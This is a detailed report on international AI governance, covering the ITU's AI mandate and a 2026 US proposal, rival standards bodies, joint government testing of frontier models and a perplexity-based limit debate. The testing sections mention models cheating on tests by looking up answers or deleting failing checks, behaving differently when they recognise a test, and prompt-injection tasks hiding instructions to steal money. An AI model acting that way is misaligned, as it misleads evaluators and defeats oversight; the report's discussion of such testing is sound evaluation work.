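Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, weighed the general case for a single body. A central institution can have more influence and prevent contradictory policies. For example, a treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. One body is also cheaper to attend than a dozen, which helps poorer countries and civil society groups.

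However, large negotiations are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, whereas the trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it works badly, it may block better efforts. "Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" warns that locking in a poor design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

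Their most serious objection is that strict rules discourage states from joining. Governments weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Trager and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by using market access to make strict rules attractive. That could work for middle-sized economies, but the organisation might still have to weaken its standards to attract the United States or China.

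Cihon and colleagues suggest starting with a critical mass of willing states, and Trager and colleagues consider a small initial group. FATF is an encouraging precedent, since it began with 16 members and no treaty. However, its founders included the countries with the largest financial centres, which other countries' banks could not easily do without. A group of AI regulators that included neither the United States nor China would not have the same advantage.

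### An assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compared how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing that grew out of an annual Chinese internet conference. Two Chinese researchers led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the proposal to certify states. Chinese institutions supplied the writing group, and the contributors included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and foreign organisations such as Britain's standards body.

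The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, based on laws, official notices and other public information up to 31 August 2026. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each country one of five grades on every indicator. They did not calculate an overall score or rank the countries. The sample had 13 high-income countries, including the United States, and 11 others, including China, India and Brazil.

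Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at testing AI or checking compliance. About two-thirds had what the report calls "relatively stable arrangements" for writing and updating standards. More than 40% had such arrangements for independent verification, but only about a quarter had them for incident reporting and a fifth for controls on deployment. ICAO found a similar gap between making rules and acting on problems, even after decades of audits.

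Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had stable arrangements for the indicator that combines recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. This result mostly reflects enforcement. To earn one of the top two grades, a country had to have worked with foreign authorities on an AI case, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and set up either a complaints channel or a system for reviewing foreign services. Italy's order in January 2025 to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would count as such a ruling. Membership of the international accreditation arrangements mattered only for the highest grade. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many countries would accept a foreign AI certificate.

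The World Internet Conference warns that a country may have an arrangement even if there is no public evidence of it. Governments may well share test results or incident reports in confidence, so a secretive country could get a worse grade than an open one that does less. ICAO's auditors can visit the regulator and ask for evidence, whereas these researchers could only read what each country had published. Governments would probably want stronger evidence before relying on a foreign AI regulator, and some would distrust an assessment led from Beijing. The report recommends that countries first compare methods and test models together, and explore recognition of each other's results later.

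## Which bodies may write rules for AI

No treaty gives one international body general authority over AI. Several organisations claim part of the field under mandates that governments gave them for other purposes, such as running telecommunications or protecting human rights. Most can publish only voluntary texts, but governments still care who writes them. In November 2026, at the four-yearly governing conference of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United States tried to bar the agency from AI governance altogether.

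### Mandates and legal effect

| Body | Who belongs | What it produces on AI | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 states, plus companies and other organisations | Standards for AI in telecommunications, training, advice | Voluntary |
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies | Standards for AI in any industry | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states, but others can join its AI convention | A treaty on AI and human rights | Binds states that ratify it |
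| OECD and G7 | 38 and 7 countries | Principles, and a form on which developers report their practices | Not binding |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | All 193 UN members; 40 experts | Discussion and scientific reports | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that choose to join | Cooperation on AI development and rules | Depends on what members accept |

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, was founded in 2017 and wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The American national standards body runs the committee's secretariat. The Canadian company's service for ranking job applicants falls within SC 42's field, while the ITU would have more to do with the networks that carry the rankings to employers.

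The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only binding text in the table. Countries that join its convention must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, each country can apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks in another suitable way. A government could therefore join and still regulate the ranking service quite lightly. Countries do not have to apply the convention to national security. The parties review each other's reports at a conference, and the convention has no court or inspectorate.

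The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it, and it did not reach that number in its first year. The Council's treaty office publishes the current list of ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing alone does not commit a country to the convention's obligations.

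The OECD's 2019 AI principles are a recommendation, which governments support politically but have no legal duty to follow. The OECD also runs the reporting system for the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to complete a questionnaire on topics such as how they look for risks and protect their models from theft. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not check whether they are true.

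The two UN bodies are newer. The General Assembly created them in a resolution that Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates to 26 August 2025. They are the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting, and a scientific panel that summarises evidence without prescribing policy. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, negotiators specified in June 2025 that the resolution concerned only non-military AI. Governments discuss military AI in other forums, including a series of summits described by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

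The panel's 40 members serve for three years, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Two members are American and two are Chinese. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

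The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Under the programme reproduced in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, governments were to share their priorities, experiences and lessons rather than negotiate rules. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious plan, with a roadmap for global AI governance and a process for delivering it.

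China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization the same month. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier at an AI conference in Shanghai, the city China suggested for its headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way to coordinate AI rules and share the technology with poorer countries. It cannot bind states that do not join. By December 2026 it had existed for only a few months, so it had no record comparable to SC 42's or the ITU's.

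### How the ITU got its AI mandate

The ITU's main instructions on AI are in Resolution 214, which its governing conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. Such a resolution directs the ITU's work and invites members to help, but it does not require any country to change its AI laws.

Canada and the United States wanted to keep the ITU's role in AI small. Their draft *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), submitted before the conference, would have confined the work to telecommunications. The ITU could study how AI might make networks more efficient and help extend the networks that AI services need. The draft also noted that the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, had already issued guidance on trustworthy AI, so the ITU had little reason to write its own.

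The conference combined this draft with a European one to produce ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which still limited the agency to its "mandate and core competencies". It dropped the line about existing guidance but still listed other bodies working on AI standards and principles, including the OECD and the parent committee of SC 42. It also gave more attention to the challenges of AI and to advice for developing countries. It does not mention AI governance, regulation or ethics, so it neither instructs the ITU to work on them nor forbids it from doing so.

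The agency's AI work then grew well beyond network efficiency. The ITU secretary-general's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 100 AI activities and over 470 standards and related publications, finished or in progress. Many concern telecommunications, such as methods for using AI to manage 5G networks. Others include a farming advice service in Lesotho, planned AI clubs in African schools and help with national AI strategies. The ITU also runs a course on AI governance, covering ethics and law, in which participants draft five-year plans for their countries.

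The secretary-general based this work on several mandates, including later ITU resolutions from 2024 and 2025 and decisions of the UN General Assembly, so governments had approved at least part of the expansion. But the ITU now does more than someone who read only Resolution 214 would expect.

### The American proposal of 2026

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN that the United States would call AI "super intelligence". He rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). The next day, ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported that the State Department had since ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use the new term in all communications.

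The United States brought the new policy to the ITU a month later. On 25 October, 15 days before the conference opened in Doha, the ITU posted an American proposal to rewrite Resolution 214. It posted eight other American proposals the same day, according to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski wrote that the three main changes would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics.

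Rutkowski counted five other proposals on the resolution and called them modest. They came from the African Telecommunication Union, the Arab states, Australia, the European administrations in CEPT, and China, India and Viet Nam together. In April, the presentation *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026) had listed AI as a topic on which Europe saw common ground with other regions. The American proposal was therefore the outlier among the attempts to revise the text.

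The change of name could have had practical effects. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under that meaning, a resolution on super intelligence would not cover the fairly simple software that predicts faults in a phone network, the kind of AI the United States wanted the ITU to study in 2022. Diplomats could have added a definition, but the ITU's other resolutions and hundreds of technical documents would still have used the old term.

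The prohibition would have mattered more because it could have ended the course on AI governance and much of the help with national strategies. The ITU also shares the secretariat of the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel with UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office, and a ban on supporting AI governance would have been hard to reconcile with organising a conference on it.

The United States wanted a narrow role for the ITU in both 2022 and 2026. In 2022 it pointed to other international bodies that were already working on trustworthy AI, but by 2026 it opposed much of that work too.

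In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted in March, the United States asked for no change to the ITU's founding treaties and argued that members could adjust the agency's direction by quicker means. The country also remained in the ITU, which manages the international use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, although it had announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. In Doha, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who leads the ITU, won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham's *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

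### What the conference agreed

The conference ended on 27 November. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the document that collects its decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. A much higher share signed than at the 2012 treaty conference. The other 21 did not necessarily object, since delegations sometimes leave early or lack authority to sign.

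*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the public summary, which calls for the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies". The summary supports international AI standards and best practices that make communications technologies more efficient and resilient. It also includes a promise to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

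The ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public cannot yet compare the new wording of Resolution 214 with the old. CircleID noted that the closing announcement also does not explain how delegates settled several disputes about the internet.

The summary uses "AI" throughout, so the American name probably did not prevail across the conference's texts. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) reported that governments had agreed to expand the ITU's AI work, which would be an unlikely way to describe a victory for the United States. But the summary never mentions AI governance, regulation or ethics. Delegates could have rejected the prohibition, softened it into a reminder about the ITU's mandate, or accepted part of it in exchange for the language on standards. The summary's support for technical standards for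 communications is consistent with all three outcomes.

The chair said the conference had reached consensus on its decisions. If the United States joined that consensus, other countries may well have had to offer it something. The final text of Resolution 214 will show whether they did, in its title, its list of permitted work and any new sentence on governance.

### What the main powers want

#### The United States: standards led by industry

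The American preference for industry-led standards rests on a good record. Engineers built the internet on technical standards from open groups in which governments have no votes. Similarly, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it in 2025. The ITU was still working on its own standards for communication between AI agents in 2026.

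Companies also know the most about frontier models and can revise a specification in weeks. A UN agency has to satisfy governments that may want AI standards for other reasons, such as controlling what people can read. The complaint about duplication is also reasonable. ITU reports that UN bodies listed 729 AI projects in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier.

This argument works best for standards that let products connect, because every company gains from compatibility. A safety test could delay a company's product, so developers have less reason to agree on a demanding one. An industry group may also pay little attention to people who neither build nor buy the product, such as the job applicants ranked by the Canadian company's service.

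#### China: a forum open to every state

China argues that every country should have a say in rules that will affect it, which smaller forums such as the G7 do not offer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that G7 leaders met frontier AI executives at Évian within weeks of the UN dialogue, to which all 193 member states were invited. Most of the world's people live in countries outside both the G7 and the OECD, and many of them use the same AI models as people in member countries.

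The position has won support in the UN General Assembly, which in 2024 unanimously adopted a Chinese-led resolution on fair conditions for AI development in rich and poor countries (Razdan, *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*). The Assembly had adopted an American-led resolution on safe AI by consensus a few months earlier, so the two countries disagreed less then than they later did. China has also worked through the ITU. APT's *New Res (AI)* lists a proposal from the Asia-Pacific telecommunications body for ITU standards on AI safety and trustworthiness, led by China with help from India, Malaysia and Iran.

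Universal membership makes a rule more legitimate, but the rule can still be bad. Governments that censor their citizens would have the same vote as those that do not, and a text that all of them can accept may be vague. The argument also applies less well to China's new organisation than to the UN, because China, as host and founder, could have far more influence than other members.

#### The European Union: enforceable rights

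The EU first considers the people an AI system affects. If the ranking service wrongly rejects an older applicant, the company's membership of a standards committee does little to help that applicant. A law can give the applicant a right to complain and give a regulator the power to investigate and fine the company. The AI Act does this inside the EU, and the Council of Europe convention lets other countries accept the same basic principles without copying the Act. European governments can therefore support modest technical work at the ITU while relying on the Act and the convention to protect rights.

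Late standards and postponed duties weaken the case for copying the EU's system, and smaller countries would struggle to afford its regulators and assessors. The convention is more flexible, but partly because it gives governments wide discretion in how they deal with private companies, which supply most of the AI that people use.

#### Developing countries: a seat and practical help

Many developing countries want to help write the rules and to have the staff to apply them. The ITU gives every member state a vote and also trains people. In 2025 it trained 253 people from 16 countries in AI technology and standards at workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia. Its course on AI governance began in Geneva with participants from 33 countries.

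Egypt led negotiations on an ITU resolution that requires technical assistance with a strong focus on developing nations, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. In April 2026, African ministers adopted the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* after a meeting on AI governance, peace and security.

The American prohibition would have had practical consequences for these countries. A ministry with two AI specialists cannot send people to SC 42, the OECD and the Council of Europe, but it may already have a diplomat who follows the ITU. The United States could fairly answer that national governments, companies or universities could provide the training instead, although a regulator might not want to learn from AI companies how to supervise them. The ITU partly shares this problem, because Google's philanthropic arm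 is a partner in the planned school clubs.

### Two definitions of an AI system

Rival forums could easily publish conflicting rules. The definition of an AI system is a useful test of whether they do, because SC 42 and the OECD have each published one, and a company has to know which of its products count as AI systems before it can apply any other rule.

In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues objectives defined by humans and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. SC 42's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, used similar terms in 2022, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition. It removed the reference to humans, because a system can also learn objectives that nobody wrote down, and specified that the system *infers* from its input how to produce an output. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention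 follow the revised wording closely.

Suppose an employer uses a small program that applies a human-written rule, deducting ten points from any applicant without a degree. The program arguably counts as an AI system under the 2022 ISO/IEC definition, since engineers built it to make recommendations for a human purpose. It normally does not count under the AI Act, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. A company that used the ISO/IEC definition for its inventory of AI systems could list programs that the Act does not regulate.

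The mismatch would create some paperwork for the company but would not force it to break one rule to follow another. It matters even less for frontier AI. A general-purpose chatbot easily meets the OECD's definition, and it should also meet the ISO/IEC one because its developers chose its training objectives. The forums have divided the work here in an untidy but workable way. Legislators have mostly taken the scope of their laws from the OECD, while engineers use SC 42's vocabulary in more detailed standards.

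Standards bodies can avoid friction by writing a standard together. The ITU and ISO/IEC jointly developed JPEG AI, a standard for compressing images with neural networks. If each had published its own format, a phone that supported one might have been unable to open a picture saved in the other. The ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE also share a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications, so a committee can check what exists before it starts a new project.

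Safety rules lack immediate pressure to converge, because two bodies could define an unacceptable risk differently for years, and each country's regulators could apply their own version, without any product visibly failing. The conflict would appear only when one country asked another to accept its assessment of a model. Duplicate work at the ITU and SC 42 is a smaller danger than it looks, because the two already cooperate and many of the same countries belong to both. A split between an American-led group of companies and a Chinese-led group of states would be harder to repair, since neither side would have much reason to adopt the other's tests.

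## Common tests for frontier models

A country can safely rely on a foreign laboratory's test of a frontier model only if its own laboratory would have got a similar result. Laboratories can get similar results on simple question-and-answer tests if they first agree on many small settings. There is much less evidence that they can do so when testing the abilities that worry governments most, such as helping a novice build a weapon. Developers and regulators broadly agree on which dangers to look for, but they measure them differently and have no common threshold for action.

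### What an evaluation measures

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks and score its answers against a key, a computer check or a marking guide. A *safeguard evaluation* measures how well the model's protections work. Testers make requests that the model should refuse, often disguising them, and count how often it complies. A model might be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but almost always refuse to, so it would look dangerous in a capability evaluation and safe in a safeguard evaluation.

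Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, lists the settings that testers should record. A model may fail a task it can do if the prompt is unclear. Testers can set many models to reason for longer before answering, which usually raises both the score and the cost. Companies that host the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can read, so one laboratory may unknowingly test a weaker version than another.

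The number of attempts can matter as much as any of these. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt, a laboratory that allows one attempt would report a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows five and counts any success would report about 83%. This is because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Both figures would be correct, but a regulator who compared them might think the second laboratory had tested a far more capable model.

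A model with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, can do work that a plain chatbot cannot, but it can also cheat on tests by looking up answers online or deleting the checks its code fails. The institutes recommend switching off internet access when a task doesn't need it, and reading transcripts to see how the model reached its answers.

Two laboratories with identical settings would still get slightly different scores, because a model does not always give the same answer. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, one laboratory could easily report 66% and another 74%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Testers can report when a model's output mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

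#### One model with two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test built from unfamiliar puzzle environments, can depend heavily on the setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Fable therefore beats Astra when both use the standard setup, although Astra's best score is higher.

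A customer choosing between the two models might prefer results from tests run under equal conditions. A regulator worried about misuse should care more about each model's best score, because a determined attacker will also adapt the setup to the model. But a second laboratory would find an adapted setup harder to reproduce, and might need the developer's help.

The institutes' guidance separates obtaining a model's answers from scoring them. Testers should always score answers in the same way, but they may adjust how they obtain them to find out the most a model can do. They should make those adjustments on one set of questions and report the result on another. Otherwise, they may find a setup that happens to suit the test questions and overestimate the model's ability, which the guidance calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

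### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates the work. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the new name as a shift away from safety institutions towards measurement methods.

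The network has run three joint testing exercises:

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | Several |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against five kinds of harmful request | Ten |
| Third, July 2025 | One larger closed model and one smaller open model for fraud and data leaks; separate cybersecurity tests | AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks | Nine for fraud and data leaks |

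The first exercise used public tests with fairly clear answers. Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, concluded from it that testing in several languages was feasible and that the participants needed to align their methods.

#### Safeguards in ten languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated 699 English prompts into nine other languages, though only partially for some. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages then checked its judgements.

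*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, but within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection was weakest against trick prompts and strongest against intellectual property violations. A laboratory that tested only in English would therefore have slightly overestimated the protection for users of most other languages.

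The answers were also hard to mark. In Cantonese, Malay and some other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would be impolite. A marker who looked for an explicit "no" could easily misread such an answer. Some human markers changed their minds when they reread an answer.

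Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese on slightly different computing setups. This was close to what mutual recognition requires, but it covered only two languages. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and the institutes judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the main analysis. This suggests that a laboratory can reproduce its own results, but it does not show that laboratories using different prompts, judges or translations would agree.

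#### Agents and the meaning of a pass

In the third exercise, Singapore led the tests on fraud and data leaks, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). France and South Korea tried their own variations of the fraud and data-leak tests.

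To test agents for fraud and data leaks, the institutes gathered 158 tasks, mostly from public collections. They gave the agents simulated tools so that a test could not send a real email or move real money. They wrote fixed tool responses instead of having another AI model generate them, so that agents faced the same situation in every language.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the institutes defined a pass. If a user asked for a fake passport, the agent had to refuse. If a user asked it to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to steal money, the agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the harmless work. Refusing the whole task counted as a failure. Two laboratories could therefore give the same refusal opposite marks if they disagreed about what the user intended.

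Two AI judges marked each task alongside people, so the institutes could measure how often each judge disagreed with the people. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) stresses that the aim was to improve the tests, not to rank the models. The exercises should therefore not count as safety approvals for the models. The United States is a member of the network but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

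#### What the network has agreed since

After meeting in San Diego in 2025, members reported eight areas of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and attention to different languages, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from Britain's AI Security Institute. They had not agreed how flexible a common report form should be, or how to test a complete AI service rather than the model inside it.

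More detailed guidance followed when members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance builds on a NIST draft and lists what testers should record: the exact model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the reasoning effort, the safeguards and the scoring method. Testers should also keep full logs, run each question several times and check an AI judge's scores against a sample of human ones.

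This is common guidance, not an international standard with a pass mark. It covers only tests that a computer can mark, and excludes safeguard testing, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed most fully on the tests that are easiest to repeat, but assessing many of the most serious risks requires the other kinds.

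### The EU code and company frameworks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the closest thing to a shared set of requirements. The European Commission published it in July 2025, and about two dozen companies had signed by August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the initial list of signatories.

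The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The developer must set levels of unacceptable risk in advance, test the model and send the EU's AI Office a report before release. It must normally also use independent outside evaluators.

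According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires these tests to have three qualities. *Internal validity* means that the score reflects the ability in question rather than, say, answers that leaked into the training data. *External validity* means that the result holds outside the test, and *reproducibility* means that others can repeat it. These are the right qualities for mutual recognition, but the code lets the developer choose most of the tests and the unacceptable levels.

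Companies must meet the AI Act's duties whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to check signatories mainly against the code. A company that has not signed must show that it complies with the Act in another way, and can expect more requests for information. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

#### Similar dangers, different thresholds

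Leading developers had already written their own safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to identify levels of risk they would consider intolerable. The table shows the first serious thresholds in three developers' frameworks, as published by late 2025, alongside the EU code's list. Companies often revise these frameworks.

| Danger | EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
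|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Named risk | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices to create known threats | Help for people with low to medium resources |
| Cyberattacks | Named risk | Monitored, but no formal threshold | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important flaws | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
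| Faster AI research | One of the capabilities to consider | Replaces an entry-level researcher | Equals a mid-career research assistant for every researcher | Substantially faster progress than in the past |
| Manipulation | Named risk | No threshold | No threshold | Substantial changes to people's beliefs in high-stakes settings |

The weapons threshold is the most widely shared. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a model that helps people with basic technical backgrounds produce such weapons as its example of a danger that developers define in advance. It describes a test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. If 20% succeed without the model and 35% with it, the model raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. None of the three frameworks specifies whether 15 points would count as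 "significant" or "meaningful" help.

Developers could also choose different novices, allow them different amounts of time or simulate different steps. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about safety arguments in general, that organisations have no standard set of terms, so two companies may both claim that a model is "robust" and mean different things. The frameworks could therefore give regulators a common list of subjects to ask about, but regulators cannot readily compare one company's statement that it is below its weapons threshold with another's.

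The independence of the testers also matters. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside experts who work inside AI companies. The letter argues that evaluators should control what they publish and should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one or accept payment that depends on their findings. A developer could still pay evaluators a fixed fee under these conditions, so they reduce the conflict of interest found in private certification but don't remove it.

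### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a measure that avoids many of these choices. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, the proposal followed a September call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down together.

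A language model first learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it did not see in training. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

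Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. OpenAI published figures measured on its internal computer code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to Cornelißen.

Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from prediction, and that later training and tools mainly put that intelligence to use. Under his proposal, each developer could adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connected the idea to a White House accord in which AI labs had agreed to develop safety standards.

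Perplexity makes it easier for two laboratories to get the same result, because they calculate it from the model's probabilities and do not have to choose a tool, mark answers or agree on a number of attempts. But testers would need access to the model as it was before its later training, a version that leading developers usually do not share.

#### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

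Loss covers only the initial stage of training. In a second stage, *reinforcement learning*, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

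Anthropic used its own capability scores to judge a competitor's models, but OpenAI's figures support the same point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He attributed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them to later training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

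Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

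Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. The second model looks worse only because it uses longer tokens. Laboratories could correct this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also need to use the same text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are comparable, because the companies use different data and units. A common test text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train their models on it.

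Perplexity looks useful as an early sign of how strong a model may become, but too narrow and too easy to manipulate to serve as the only limit. Kaplan suggests also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what regulators want to know about the danger, but they again depend on prompts, tools, effort and judges, which makes them harder for laboratories to reproduce than perplexity.

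### Whether to write standards now

Many specialists fear that early standards would lock in immature methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the science. Tests can also become outdated quickly. Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), but by November one had scored 100%. A pass mark chosen in March might have become meaningless before a committee could draft a standard.

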